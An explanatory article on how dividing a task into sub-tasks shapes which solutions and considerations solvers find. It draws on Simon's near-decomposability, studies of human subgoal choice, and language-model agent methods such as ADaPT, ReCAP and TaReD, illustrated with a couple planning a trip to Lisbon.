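# How task decomposition shapes which solutions and considerations are found

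## What it means to divide a task, and why solvers do it

Task decomposition, or division for short, is splitting a task into sub-tasks whose results a solver later combines into one answer. Firms do it when they set up departments, programmers do it when they split software into modules, and developers now build it into computer systems that reason in ordinary language. Solvers usually divide a task to save effort. But where they divide it also affects who looks at what, and two sensible divisions of the same problem can lead to different answers.

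A couple planning five days in Lisbon can divide the work by type of booking, with one finding flights and the other a hotel. Each compares prices and picks the cheapest acceptable offer. The flight lands at half past midnight, and the hotel's reception closes at eleven. Neither made a mistake in their own part, but neither part included how to get into the room on the first night. If they divide the planning by day instead, whoever plans the first day has to fit the landing, the ride into town and the check-in into one timetable, and immediately notices that reception will be closed. But planning by day can miss the hotel's discount for stays of four nights or more, because someone looking for a bed for Tuesday has no reason to ask about it.

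### The terms

A *sub-task* is a part of a task that a solver receives or takes up as a unit of work with its own goal. The *decomposer* writes the sub-tasks and the *solver* carries them out, though one person often does both. A solver's *context* is the information in view while working on a sub-task. In a *handoff*, one solver passes instructions or results to another, some of which may be lost on the way. *Recombination* turns the results into an answer to the whole task, as when the couple in the Lisbon case put flight and hotel into one itinerary. A *consideration* is any fact, cause, objective or objection that bears on the answer, such as the reception's closing time, whether or not anybody thinks of it.

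Much of the recent evidence on dividing tasks comes from language models. A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers a question by producing one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Its *context* is the text that a user or another program supplies, plus what the model has written so far. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search the web, run code or call other models, and then continue from the results. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

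*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) illustrates the tradeoff between working with a long context and relying on handoffs with an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. The task description takes up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400 (plausible figures that Anchan and Sen chose for illustration). An agent that works through the ledger alone has 21,000 tokens in view when it reaches the fiftieth transaction. If a fresh agent instead takes over after every five transactions, starting from the task description and a 300-token summary by its predecessor, the agent that handles the fiftieth has only 3,300 tokens in view, but its only information about the first 45 transactions is the summary.

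### Kinds of division

A task can be divided sequentially, in parallel, or recursively. In a *sequential* division, a sub-task depends on the result of an earlier one, as when the couple settle the dates, then the flight, then the hotel. In a *parallel* division, no sub-task depends on another, so several solvers can work at once. In a *recursive* division, a solver may split its own sub-task, and the solvers of those smaller parts may do the same.

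Designers of agent systems often write the choice between parallel and sequential division into the instructions they give the model. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small language models, has a prompt for each. The parallel prompt calls for two to five independent, self-contained sub-tasks, while the sequential prompt calls for dependent ones, with a field that lists what each depends on. Both prompts require the sub-tasks together to cover every aspect of the original task. Under the parallel prompt, the model has to produce independent parts even if the task has none. For example, opening hours can make the choices of flights and hotels depend on each other, even though the two look independent.

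*AdaptOrch* (2026) requires more information at this stage. Its decomposer lists the inputs each sub-task needs from the others and rates the coupling between them as none, weak, strong or critical. The resulting graph determines which sub-tasks run in parallel and which have to wait, and a synthesis step then recombines the outputs. When synthesis fails, the system revises its coupling estimates and tries another arrangement. This is sensible because the original ratings are guesses made before any work has begun.

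Recursive division leaves even more decisions to the model. The agents in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) can delegate sub-tasks to new instances of themselves, which can delegate in turn. At each level, the parent agent decides whether to delegate, what instructions to give each child, what form the output should take, whether the children run in series or in parallel, and how to combine their results.

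Divisions also differ in when the solver makes them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, distinguish *decomposition-first* methods, which list all the sub-tasks before work starts, from *interleaved* methods, which create one sub-task at a time and choose the next based on the last result. This timing affects what a solver can notice. A couple who book the flight first and see that it arrives late can make "find a hotel with a night desk" their next sub-task, whereas a couple working from a fixed list would have to revise the list to add it.

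Liu and colleagues also distinguish methods by the number of calls they make to the model. A chain of thought divides the task within a single call, so the model can see every earlier step. Other methods spread the work over several calls, and someone has to decide what each call receives. Neither approach is better on every task. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, Liu and colleagues compared chain of thought with a multi-call method that plans first and allows parallel branches. On school mathematics problems, chain of thought scored 93.5 and the branching plan 90.8. On a test that requires a story to include the answers to five trivia questions, the branching plan scored 64.3 and chain of thought 49.6. A likely reason is that steps in a calculation build on each other, while the trivia questions are unrelated. The branching plan also used about four times as many tokens. The gaps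 may well differ for stronger models, but the arithmetic of search would lead one to expect results to depend on the structure of the task.

### Why dividing pays

Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. Each choice doubles the number of possible plans, so there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, and a solver who wants to be certain of the best one has to compare them all. Now suppose the choices fall into four groups of five, and the best setting of each group does not depend on the other three. Each group has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 settings, so finding the best setting of each group separately takes 4 × 32 = 128 trials in total. In general, *n* such choices in *g* equal groups need *g* × 2<sup>*n*/*g*</sup> trials. Dividing the task saves work because the numbers of settings in the groups are added instead of multiplied.

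Sequential divisions produce the same kind of saving through *subgoals*, the intermediate states a solver aims for on the way to the final goal. If a puzzle offers ten possible moves at each of 20 steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences to search. Four evenly spaced subgoals divide this into five four-step searches of 10,000 sequences each, or 50,000 in total. This works only if the subgoals lie on a route to the solution.

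In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) illustrated the point with a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need, on average, fifty billion billion attempts. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at the right number, the burglar can set the dials one by one, and the average falls to 10 × 50 = 500 attempts.

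Without the click, the independence of the dials would not have helped the burglar. The correct numbers on a sound lock's dials are also unrelated to each other, but the burglar cannot work dial by dial because there is no way to tell whether one dial is right until all ten are. Dividing a search helps when the solver can judge a part before the whole is finished. A traveller who compares trips by total price can do this by changing only the hotel and seeing whether the total goes up or down.

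Dividing a task also limits how much work a solver loses when interrupted. Simon illustrates this with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about a thousand parts each. When the telephone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, which falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of the larger units, so he loses only the unit he is working on. Simon estimated that, with a one per cent chance of interruption at each part, Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. He warned against taking such figures literally as a model of biological evolution, his larger subject. The mechanism applies more easily to problem-solving, where a partial result that the solver can recognise as progress serves as the finished unit.

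Solvers also have simpler reasons to divide a task. Several can work at the same time, and each can specialise. Simon also observed that a person processes information more nearly in series than in parallel and can carry on only one conversation at a time. Someone with a large task therefore has to work on it in parts, whatever its structure.

### What the saving assumes

The figure of 128 trials holds only if the groups do not interact. *Interdependence* means that the best choice in one part depends on the choice in another, as it does in the Lisbon trip. Suppose the night flight costs €180 and an afternoon flight €300, while the hotel with the early-closing reception costs €400 and one with a night desk €450. The cheapest flight and the cheapest hotel add up to €580, but the traveller would arrive after reception had closed. The cheapest trip that works costs €630 and includes the more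 expensive hotel, which nobody would pick by comparing hotels alone.

A solver who knows that some parts interact can search them together, but this takes more trials. If two of the four groups of five interact, they become one group of ten with 1,024 settings, and the total rises from 128 trials to 1,088. If three interact, it rises to 32,800. If all four interact, the solver needs 1,048,576 trials, the same number as without dividing the task.

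Most real problems fall between two extremes, one where groups of parts don't interact and one where everything is tied equally tightly to everything else. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible compared with those inside the parts. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, then after several hours each room will have evened out internally, while large differences between rooms may remain. After several days the whole building will be at nearly one temperature.

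To put this mathematically, let *r<sub>ij</sub>* be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. If a table of these rates lists the cubicles room by room, the large rates form square blocks along the diagonal, and every rate outside the blocks is below some small number ε. In the short run, each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each room depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building as a whole.

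This result is encouraging for anyone dividing a task. Solvers can work separately for a while without much harm, and when they need to know about each other's work, a summary may be enough. The couple can choose restaurants day by day, for instance, as long as each knows how much money is left. But the result depends on where the task is divided. If Simon's building is divided into the northern halves of all the rooms and the southern halves, the boundary passes through the thin partitions, where heat flows fastest. This is a bad division, even though the building is as nearly decomposable as before.

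Simon conceded that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought the property common in nature because complex systems evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his work, objects that his picture is significantly incomplete for social processes because he never took up the assumptions of later research on complex adaptive systems. Simon also suggested that important systems that are complex but not hierarchic may largely escape our observation and understanding, in which case the world would look more divisible than it is. So near-decomposability is something to check for in a given task. Factored cognition is one approach that relies on it. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from the machine learning research organisation Ought, describes the approach as breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly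 independent tasks", so a good deal depends on how independent those tasks are.

### Solutions and considerations

Dividing a task affects which solutions solvers generate and test, and also which considerations enter their reasoning. These two effects are easy to confuse. Marengo and Dosi's *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving* treats firms and markets as arrangements that determine which designs come up for selection at all. Simon touched on the second effect when he discussed outlines. An outline has room for relations among its main headings and within each heading, but not for detailed relations between sub-points under different headings, so that information is likely to be lost.

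Solvers can miss solutions without missing considerations, and vice versa. The couple may know when the reception closes but never consider combining the night flight with the more expensive hotel, because each settled their own booking first. Or they may compare the price of every combination of flight and hotel in the city, and never learn that receptions close.

Checking the sub-tasks one at a time catches neither failure. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that when agents are trained to delegate, a reward for solving sub-tasks doesn't show whether those were the right sub-tasks to create. The couple would earn that reward because they found both the cheapest flight and the cheapest hotel.

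## How people and language models choose the sub-tasks

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) introduces a theory of how people choose subgoals with the example of someone who wants to post a letter after work. This person rarely walks from the office to the post office, so they may plan to go to a familiar café first and then on from there. The café is a good subgoal if it makes the walk much easier to plan and only a little longer.

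### Three levels of planning

The theory represents a task as a graph, which consists of *states* (such as places in a town) and links between states that are one step apart. *Action-level planning* finds a route from a state *s* to a subgoal *z*. A search algorithm does this work, and it needs some time *t* to return a route π. The value of heading for *z* is the expected reward of the route minus the expected run-time:

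*R*<sub>Alg</sub>(*s*, *z*) = Σ<sub>π,*t*</sub> *P*<sub>Alg</sub>(π, *t* | *s*, *z*) [*R*(π) − *t*]

*P*<sub>Alg</sub> is the probability that the algorithm returns route π after time *t*. The reward *R*(π) is minus the number of states on the route, so a route of 10 states that took 40 units of search has a value of −10 − 40 = −50.

*Subtask-level planning* puts subgoals in order. If *g* is the final goal and *Z* the set of available subgoals, the value of the best plan from *s* is

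*V<sub>Z</sub><sup>g</sup>*(*s*) = max<sub>*z* ∈ *Z* ∪ {*g*}</sub> { *R*<sub>Alg</sub>(*s*, *z*) + *V<sub>Z</sub><sup>g</sup>*(*z*) }

The planner picks the next subgoal that maximizes the value of getting there plus the value of the best continuation from there. The value at the goal is zero, which ends the recursion. The goal is always one of the options, so a planner with no use for the café can go straight to the post office.

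*Task decomposition*, which Correa and colleagues use in a narrower sense than usual, is the choice of the set *Z*. They assume that a person relies on the same subgoals for every errand in a town, so the value of a set is an average over errands, weighted by how often each combination of start *s*<sub>0</sub> and goal *g* comes up:

*V*(*Z*) = Σ<sub>*s*<sub>0</sub>,*g*</sub> *p*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *g*) *V<sub>Z</sub><sup>g</sup>*(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

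The best set is the one with the highest average. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the theory, compares two possible subgoals, a downtown train station and a friend's home across town. The station is a good subgoal because it is close to many good routes, while the friend's home helps only with visits to that friend.

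### What a midpoint saves

*Breadth-first search* examines every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on until it finds the goal. On an open grid where each step leads to one of four neighbouring cells, 2*d*² + 2*d* + 1 cells lie within *d* steps of the start, so finding a goal ten steps away means examining about 221 cells. With a subgoal halfway, the algorithm runs two five-step searches of 61 cells each, or 122 in total, without lengthening the route. Splitting the search saves work because the searched area grows roughly with the square of the distance. In a smaller grid that Correa and colleagues simulated, one subgoal reduced the number of states examined from 49 to 26 for breadth-first search and from 28 to 13 for A*, an algorithm that tries the most promising states first.

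The same midpoint makes a *random walk* slower. This algorithm moves to a random neighbour at each step, with no memory of where it has been, until it lands on the goal. If it has to visit the subgoal first, it often reaches the goal too early and then has to find the subgoal and return to the goal. Requiring the subgoal can never shorten the walk, because the walk still has to reach the goal. Whether a subgoal is good therefore depends on how the solver searches as well as on the task.

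A subgoal can also lie off the shortest route. Suppose the goal is ten cells due east, and count one point for every step walked and one for every cell searched:

| Subgoal | Steps walked | Cells searched | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 221 | 231 |
| The midpoint | 10 | 122 | 132 |
| One cell north of the midpoint | 12 | 170 | 182 |
| Two cells north of the midpoint | 14 | 226 | 240 |

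The subgoal one cell north makes the walk 20 per cent longer, but planning and walking together still take less effort than they would without a subgoal. The midpoint would be better still, but it may be a street corner that is useful for no other trip, whereas a landmark one block north may help with dozens. The detour adds two steps and saves 51 cells of search, so it is no longer worthwhile once a step takes more than about 25 times as much effort as looking at a cell. Someone who will walk the route every day for a year should probably do the extra planning to find the shorter path.

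### Which subgoals people choose

Earlier studies mostly used a few hand-picked graphs with an obvious bottleneck, such as a single state connecting two clusters. Nearly every theory recommends the bottleneck as a subgoal, so these graphs are of little use for telling the theories apart. Correa and colleagues instead computed which subgoals several theories recommend for all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states.

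They found that simple rules can come close to their theory's recommendations. *Betweenness centrality* measures how often a state appears on the shortest routes between other states, averaged over all starts and goals. It agreed well with the theory when the planner used *iterative deepening*, an algorithm that searches one step deep, then starts again and searches two steps deep, and so on. Iterative deepening repeats a lot of work, but it only has to store the current route. When the planner used a random walk, the theory's recommendations were closer to *degree centrality*, the number of neighbours a state has.

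Correa and colleagues ran an experiment with 30 of these graphs and analysed data from 806 people, after excluding 146 whose routes were too inefficient. Each participant learned one graph by making trips between its states. The states appeared as icons in random positions around a circle, so distances on the screen did not reflect the graph's structure. During a trip, participants saw only the links from their current position. Between the 30 longer trips, they made one-step trips that added visits to less-visited states. Afterwards they answered questions such as which location they would set as a subgoal on the way from A to B.

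Betweenness centrality predicted the answers best. For the direct question about subgoals, its improvement over random guessing, measured by a likelihood-ratio statistic, was 5,598, compared with 5,183 for the planning-cost theory with iterative deepening. Two rival theories, one that divides a graph so that the best routes have the shortest possible description and one that groups densely linked states, scored 3,930 and 3,679. How often participants had visited each state scored only 3,223, so participants were not just naming the states they had visited most.

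A simple rule predicted people's choices better than the theory that explains why the rule is sensible. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness centrality as a shortcut, since finding the best set of subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task. But calculating betweenness centrality exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the shortest routes between all pairs of states, and it is still unclear how people estimate it.

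The experiment also relies heavily on participants' reports. When several routes were equally short, participants had taken one through the subgoal they later named in 75.4 per cent of cases, a small but real difference from the 70.5 per cent expected by chance. The instructions suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the results are better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they would have divided the task unprompted. People also sometimes choose bottlenecks that the theory doesn't recommend. Correa and colleagues had earlier applied their model to a graph on which no subgoal made breadth-first search more efficient, yet participants in another team's study had overwhelmingly picked the graph's bottlenecks as the best places for a bus stop. Perhaps choosing a bus stop is a different kind of judgement from choosing a subgoal.

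### Similar preferences in trained networks

Practising finding short routes is one way to get a feel for which places are central without calculating anything. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, tested this with small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained the networks to produce shortest routes in the 30 graphs from the human experiment and in 50 larger graphs with 15 states. When several routes between two states tied for shortest, each was equally likely to be the training example. The networks then had to connect pairs of states that they had not seen during training. A version that writes the route from start to goal got 80 per cent right, and a version that fills in the states in any order got 98 per cent.

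When several routes were equally short, both versions favoured those through states with high betweenness centrality. The effect was small, but it appeared in every training run and in an older type of network. It did not appear in networks that learned from random walks, even though they learned to produce valid walks. Learning which states are connected was therefore not enough to produce the preference, which seems to have required training on efficient routes.

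Li and McClelland's result concerns routes more than subgoals. One version of their network can fill in states in any order, and the state it filled in first was usually not the one a person would name. It tended to fill in less central states at the beginning and end of the process, and central ones in between. The experiment therefore suggests where a preference for central places might come from, but it doesn't show a network dividing a task as people do.

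The preference also led to mistakes early in training, when it rose sharply and the networks sometimes sent routes through central states that did not belong on them. It weakened as the networks learned the exceptions. People who have just learned their way around a city may make similar mistakes, such as going through the central station when a side street is quicker.

On this account, people divide a task in the way that makes planning easy, which may not lead to the best solution. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2022) reaches a related conclusion from a mathematical model that penalizes an agent for the information it processes as well as the distance it travels. When the penalty on information is high, the agent may choose a longer, simpler route over a short but complicated one. This is sensible if the penalties are set correctly. But the couple planning their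 trip to Lisbon may divide it into flights and hotels because each is easy to search on its own, and never consider whether this makes them miss a better trip.

### Choosing a method from the wording of the task

A language model that writes a plan does not normally calculate the cost of carrying it out. It produces sub-tasks that look plausible given the request, in whatever form the developer has prescribed. Liu and colleagues, whose distinction between planning in advance and planning step by step came up earlier, tested how much this form matters. They compared six approaches. In addition to a direct answer and a chain of thought, they tried *plan-and-solve*, which writes a plan and follows it within one call to the model, and *ReAct*, which alternates between reasoning and acting. *Plan-and-execute* writes a list of sub-tasks and works through them in separate calls, and the branching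 plan described earlier is a version of it. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores out of 100 were:

| Approach | Competition mathematics | Writing code | Story with ten trivia answers | Questions that combine several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 17.1 | 83.6 | 51.4 | 60.3 |
| Chain of thought | 50.1 | 86.2 | 51.3 | 63.2 |
| Plan-and-solve | 49.4 | 84.5 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| ReAct | 44.7 | 89.9 | 62.7 | 53.3 |
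| Plan-and-execute | 52.1 | 82.5 | 54.3 | 63.0 |
| Branching plan | 48.0 | 84.3 | 63.9 | 65.2 |

ReAct was best at writing code and worst at questions that combine several facts. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to the structure of the tasks, and think ReAct suits coding because code needs repeated revision. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the scores, and a second test only partly supported it. When another language model graded answers to open-ended questions, the branching plan again did best on writing and chain of thought on mathematics, but chain of thought beat ReAct on coding by 6.8 to 6.4 out of 10. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ReAct being unable to run its code in that test.

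Their own method, Select-Then-Decompose, lets the model choose an approach for each question. The system prompts the model to analyse the question, name the most suitable approach and give its reasons. After the model has applied that approach, the system prompts it to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and accepts the answer if the rating is at least 0.7. Otherwise the system switches to another approach, up to three times, moving from a direct answer to the single-call methods and then to the methods that use several calls. Within each group it picks at random.

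This mostly saves money. The method scored 88.6 on the coding problems, slightly below ReAct alone, but it used about a quarter of the average number of tokens on these problems and on the questions that combine several facts. When Liu and colleagues replaced the initial choice with a random one, the coding score fell to 87.2 and the number of tokens more than tripled. Without the confidence check, the score fell to 86.0. Across the benchmarks, about 85 per cent of final answers came from approaches that need only a single call, so the method usually avoided dividing the work among separate solvers.

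These results call for some caution because Liu and colleagues based the selection prompt on patterns in the same benchmarks they used to test the method, and chose the threshold of 0.7 using one of them. However, the method also balanced score and cost well on a reading test that wasn't used to design it. They warn that a weak model may choose badly because it isn't trained to select an approach.

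In a separate test on mathematics, Liu and colleagues used models of different sizes for planning and execution. Using a larger model for execution improved the results much more than using a larger model for planning. The researchers conclude that the planner only needs a basic ability to follow instructions. This may be true of mathematics problems, where the sensible steps are often fairly standard, but it is less clear for tasks in an unfamiliar environment, where a step that looks reasonable may turn out to be very hard.

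### Dividing only after a failure

A household robot that has to put a clean mug on a desk may find one on the counter at once or may have to search every cupboard, so nobody can tell in advance whether "find a mug" needs dividing. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets the model attempt the task first. If the model reports failure, a planner divides the task into sub-tasks, typically three to five, and joins them with AND if all are necessary or OR if any one will do, as in "find a mug on the countertop" OR "find a mug in the cabinet". The system then treats each sub-task in the same way, up to a maximum depth. In terms of the planning-cost theory, it finds out whether a task is too hard by attempting it instead of estimating the effort beforehand.

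Prasad and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. In a game based on Minecraft recipes, ADaPT completed 52 per cent of the tasks, against 27 per cent for a fixed plan and 19 per cent for ReAct. In a simulated online shop, ADaPT completed 44 per cent, ReAct 32 per cent and a fixed plan 17 per cent, so dividing the task in advance did worse than not dividing it. ADaPT also divided tasks further when they required it, averaging 1.9 levels of division in successful attempts at recipes with two levels of ingredients and 2.8 at recipes with three.

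The method depends on the model detecting its own failures. If it wrongly reports success, the system moves on and never divides the sub-task. Prasad and colleagues found these reports reliable in their environments, but they acknowledge research showing that language models can be poor at evaluating their own work. Outside a game, failed attempts can also do damage as well as waste computation. For example, an agent might book the wrong flight before it detects the problem.

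Later methods change what triggers a division or what happens to the rest of the plan afterwards. *SelfGoal*, which the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) places alongside ADaPT, keeps a tree of goals and divides a sub-goal further when it gives too little specific guidance for the current situation, so it can do this before anything has failed. In *ReCAP*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), the model writes a complete list of sub-tasks, carries out only the first, and revises the others in light of the result. All levels of the plan share one context, and when the model returns from a smaller sub-task, the system puts the remaining larger plan back into that context. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that ADaPT scatters information by working on sub-tasks in separate contexts, which can lead to repeated failures.

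Zhang and colleagues tested ReCAP in a simulated kitchen, where an agent may find that another ingredient is already on the cutting board and have to change its plan. They report improvements of 32 per cent on recipes where each action finishes immediately and 29 per cent on recipes where the agent has to wait for things to cook.

*MetaDecomp* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory of procedures that worked in earlier tasks. The system stores each procedure with the state of progress in which it applies, combines suitable fragments with new steps for the current task, and revises the division as feedback arrives. It used fewer tokens than ReAct in all five settings tested. These methods change only the procedure around the model, but developers can also train the model itself to divide tasks.

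### Sub-tasks that the available tools can carry out

A sensible division of a task may still contain steps that nobody can perform. Suppose someone asks an agent to split the cost of last night's dinner among the guests. "Get the list of guests" is an obvious sub-task, but if no application keeps such a list, the agent has to use messages or calendar entries to work out who came. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TaReD* that this is a general problem, because sub-tasks written from the meaning of a request may have no matching tool or may leave out a step that the tools require.

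Giving the planner a description of every tool takes up a lot of its context and makes the relevant ones harder to find. Selecting a few tools in advance keeps the context short, but the selection may leave out one that the agent later needs. TaReD instead sorts the tools into a tree before any task begins, with broad functions near the top and individual tools at the ends of the branches. The agent explores the branches that seem relevant and uses what it finds to divide the task. If a sub-task is still too complex, the agent explores further and divides it again. The agent looks up the exact inputs and conditions of the tools only when a sub-task is ready to carry out.

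Mao and colleagues tested TaReD with GPT-5.6 Luna on difficult tasks from AppWorld, a simulated environment with 457 tools in nine applications. TaReD completed 69.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 51.3 per cent for ReAct, 46.7 per cent for ADaPT and 29.3 per cent for Plan-and-Solve, which here carried out a complete plan written in advance. ADaPT had outperformed ReAct in the 2023 experiments, so its earlier gains may not carry over. The result doesn't prove that dividing a task after failure is no longer useful, because the new test used a different model and environment, and Mao and colleagues had to adapt ADaPT to it.

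The competing methods all had to use a small set of tools selected before the task began, so the comparison does not show how much TaReD gained from dividing tasks recursively. In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues limited TaReD's recursive procedure to a preselected set of tools as well, and it completed 51.3 per cent of the tasks, the same as ReAct. Descriptions of all 457 tools raised this only to 52.0 per cent. Letting the agent look up missing tools raised it to 58.7 per cent, and giving it the tree raised it to 69.3 per cent. The improvement therefore seems to come from what the agent could learn about its tools while dividing the task, and hardly at all from recursion itself.

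These results come from one model and one environment, and exploring the tree requires extra model calls. The tree also introduces a bias, because someone had to decide which functions belong together, and each tool has one main place. An agent that follows these categories will tend to divide tasks along the same lines, even when the best solution combines tools from distant branches.

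## How a division limits the solutions that search can reach

Some divisions keep a solver from trying the best solution, however long the search lasts. The economists Marengo and Dosi built a model for working out when this happens. They wanted to compare firms with markets, but the model applies to any solver who improves a solution part by part.

### Searching one block at a time

A problem in the model consists of *N* *components*, each in state 0 or 1. A *configuration* fixes the state of every component, so 100 means component 1 is in state 1 and components 2 and 3 are in state 0. A ranking orders all 2<sup>*N*</sup> configurations from best to worst. A division groups the components into *blocks*. For example, {1,2},{3} puts components 1 and 2 in one block and component 3 in another.

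The solver starts from some configuration and tries to improve it. At each step, it changes one or more components within a single block. It keeps the new configuration if that ranks at least as high as the old one, and otherwise returns to the old one. In symbols, a solver at configuration *x* can move to *y* through block *d* if *y* ≽ *x* and *y<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* for every component *i* outside *d*.

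Solvers in the model always compare whole configurations, unlike the couple in Lisbon, who went wrong partly because each of them looked only at the price of their own booking. A solver misses the best configuration only when it never gets to try it.

A configuration is a *local optimum* for a division if no change within a single block improves it. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting configurations from which a search can reach it. The same problem can have different local optima under different divisions.

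### An example with three components

Marengo and Dosi illustrate this with an abstract ranking of eight configurations. The ranking would suit a couple who have to decide whether to rent a car (component 1), whether to stay in the city centre or on the coast (component 2), and whether to buy a public transport pass (component 3):

| Configuration | Plan | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Car, hotel on the coast, no pass | 1 |
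| 010 | No car, hotel in the centre, no pass | 2 |
| 110 | Car, hotel in the centre, no pass | 3 |
| 011 | No car, hotel in the centre, pass | 4 |
| 001 | No car, hotel on the coast, pass | 5 |
| 000 | No car, hotel on the coast, no pass | 6 |
| 111 | Car, hotel in the centre, pass | 7 |
| 101 | Car, hotel on the coast, pass | 8 |

Suppose the couple start from 001 and change one decision at a time. Renting a car would leave them paying for a pass they don't need (101, rank 8), and giving up the pass would strand them on the coast (000, rank 6). The only improvement is to move to the centre (011, rank 4). There they can walk everywhere, so they drop the pass (010, rank 2). Changing any one decision now makes the plan worse. A car is a nuisance to park in the centre, a hotel on the coast is too far away without a car, and the pass is still a waste of money. They never consider the best plan,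 which combines the car with the hotel on the coast and no pass.

Searches from 001, 011 and 010 always end at 010, the second-best plan. From 000, 110, 111 and 101, the result depends on which decision the couple change first. Only a search that starts at the best plan is certain to end there. The second-best plan therefore has the larger basin of attraction, since searches can reach it from seven configurations and the best plan from five.

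If the couple treat the car and the hotel as one decision, they can move from 010 straight to 100. Under this division, {1,2},{3}, no other configuration is a local optimum, so every search that continues long enough ends at the best plan. The two other ways of pairing the decisions don't have this effect:

| Division | Alternatives to the current plan | Starts that can never reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
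| {1},{2},{3} | 3 | 010, 011, 001 |
| {2,3},{1} | 4 | 010, 011, 001 |
| {1,3},{2} | 4 | 010 |
| {1,2},{3} | 4 | None |
| {1,2,3} (no division) | 7 | None |

All three pairings give the couple the same number of alternatives to compare. But only 100 ranks above 010, and the two plans differ in both car and hotel, so a couple at 010 can improve only by changing both together. Any division that separates the car from the hotel leaves them stuck there. From any starting plan, pairing the hotel with the pass gives no better result than deciding everything separately, although it takes more comparisons. Agents that learn each sub-task separately by reinforcement learning face a similar limit.

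### Problems with no useful division

For some problems, no division guarantees the best solution. Marengo and Dosi prove this by constructing such a problem, in which the second-best configuration differs from the best in all *N* components. A solver who starts from the second-best can improve only by changing all *N* components at once, so any division into smaller blocks leaves the solver stuck there.

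Marengo and Dosi's proof concerns the worst possible starting point, and dividing such a problem may still work well in practice. For example, suppose ten switches are scored by the number that are on, except that having all ten off scores 9.5. The proof applies because the only way to improve on 9.5 is to flip all ten switches at once. Yet a solver who flips one switch at a time, keeping only changes that raise the score, is certain to reach the best configuration from all but 11 of the 1,024 possible starting points.

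However, problems without a perfect division seem to be common. Marengo and Dosi examined random problems of a kind devised by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which the contribution of each component depends on its own state and on the states of *K* others. With 12 components, even when *K* was small, usually only blocks of 12 or slightly fewer guaranteed finding the best configuration. A few interactions can rule out a perfect division if they are spread across all the components.

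Marengo and Dosi also claim that finding the best division is harder than solving the problem. They write that this is easy to prove, but they don't give the proof. Their own procedure does take more work, because it needs a complete ranking of the configurations, which already identifies the solution. The procedure then starts with every component in its own block and merges blocks until search can reach the best configuration from any starting point.

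But solvers can learn which parts interact without ranking every solution. An engineer knows that an aircraft's seat fabric has little effect on the choice of engine, without knowing which engine is best. The claim is most convincing for unfamiliar problems, where solvers can discover how the parts interact only by trying out configurations.

### Speed against quality

A solver who will accept a good solution instead of the best one can divide a problem more finely. In the travel example, deciding everything separately always leads to one of the two best plans. Marengo and Dosi generated 100 random problems with 12 components for which only an undivided search guaranteed the best configuration. As they counted more of the top configurations as acceptable, smaller blocks were enough to reach one of them. Each component removed from the largest block roughly halves the expected search time.

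They also compared two searches on a problem of this kind. The search that changed one component at a time improved quickly and led for the first 180 steps, but then got stuck. The undivided search kept improving slowly and reached the best configuration after more than 3,000 steps. The problem has only 4,096 configurations, so by then the undivided search had had time to try a large share of them.

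Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004), in *The Value and Costs of Modularity*, ran a larger simulation with 40 components in eight groups of five. Components interacted only with others in their group. Three populations of 100 searchers started from the same random configuration. One population used blocks of one component, another used blocks of five, and the third used blocks of ten. Each searcher tried one change per step for 10,000 steps.

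All the searchers with blocks of five found the best configuration, although they tried at most one in 110 million of the possibilities. None of the others found it. Those with blocks of one got stuck at various local optima. Those with blocks of ten could in principle have reached the best configuration, but they were too slow because a block of ten has 1,024 settings, while a block of five has only 32.

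For the first few hundred steps, however, the searchers with blocks of one were ahead. Brusoni and colleagues then added competition by replacing the 20 worst-performing searchers every 50 steps with new ones that used the same block size as the most successful searchers. Blocks of one took over the population before the searchers with blocks of five could pull ahead. People who judge a way of dividing work by its early results could likewise choose one that does worse in the long run.

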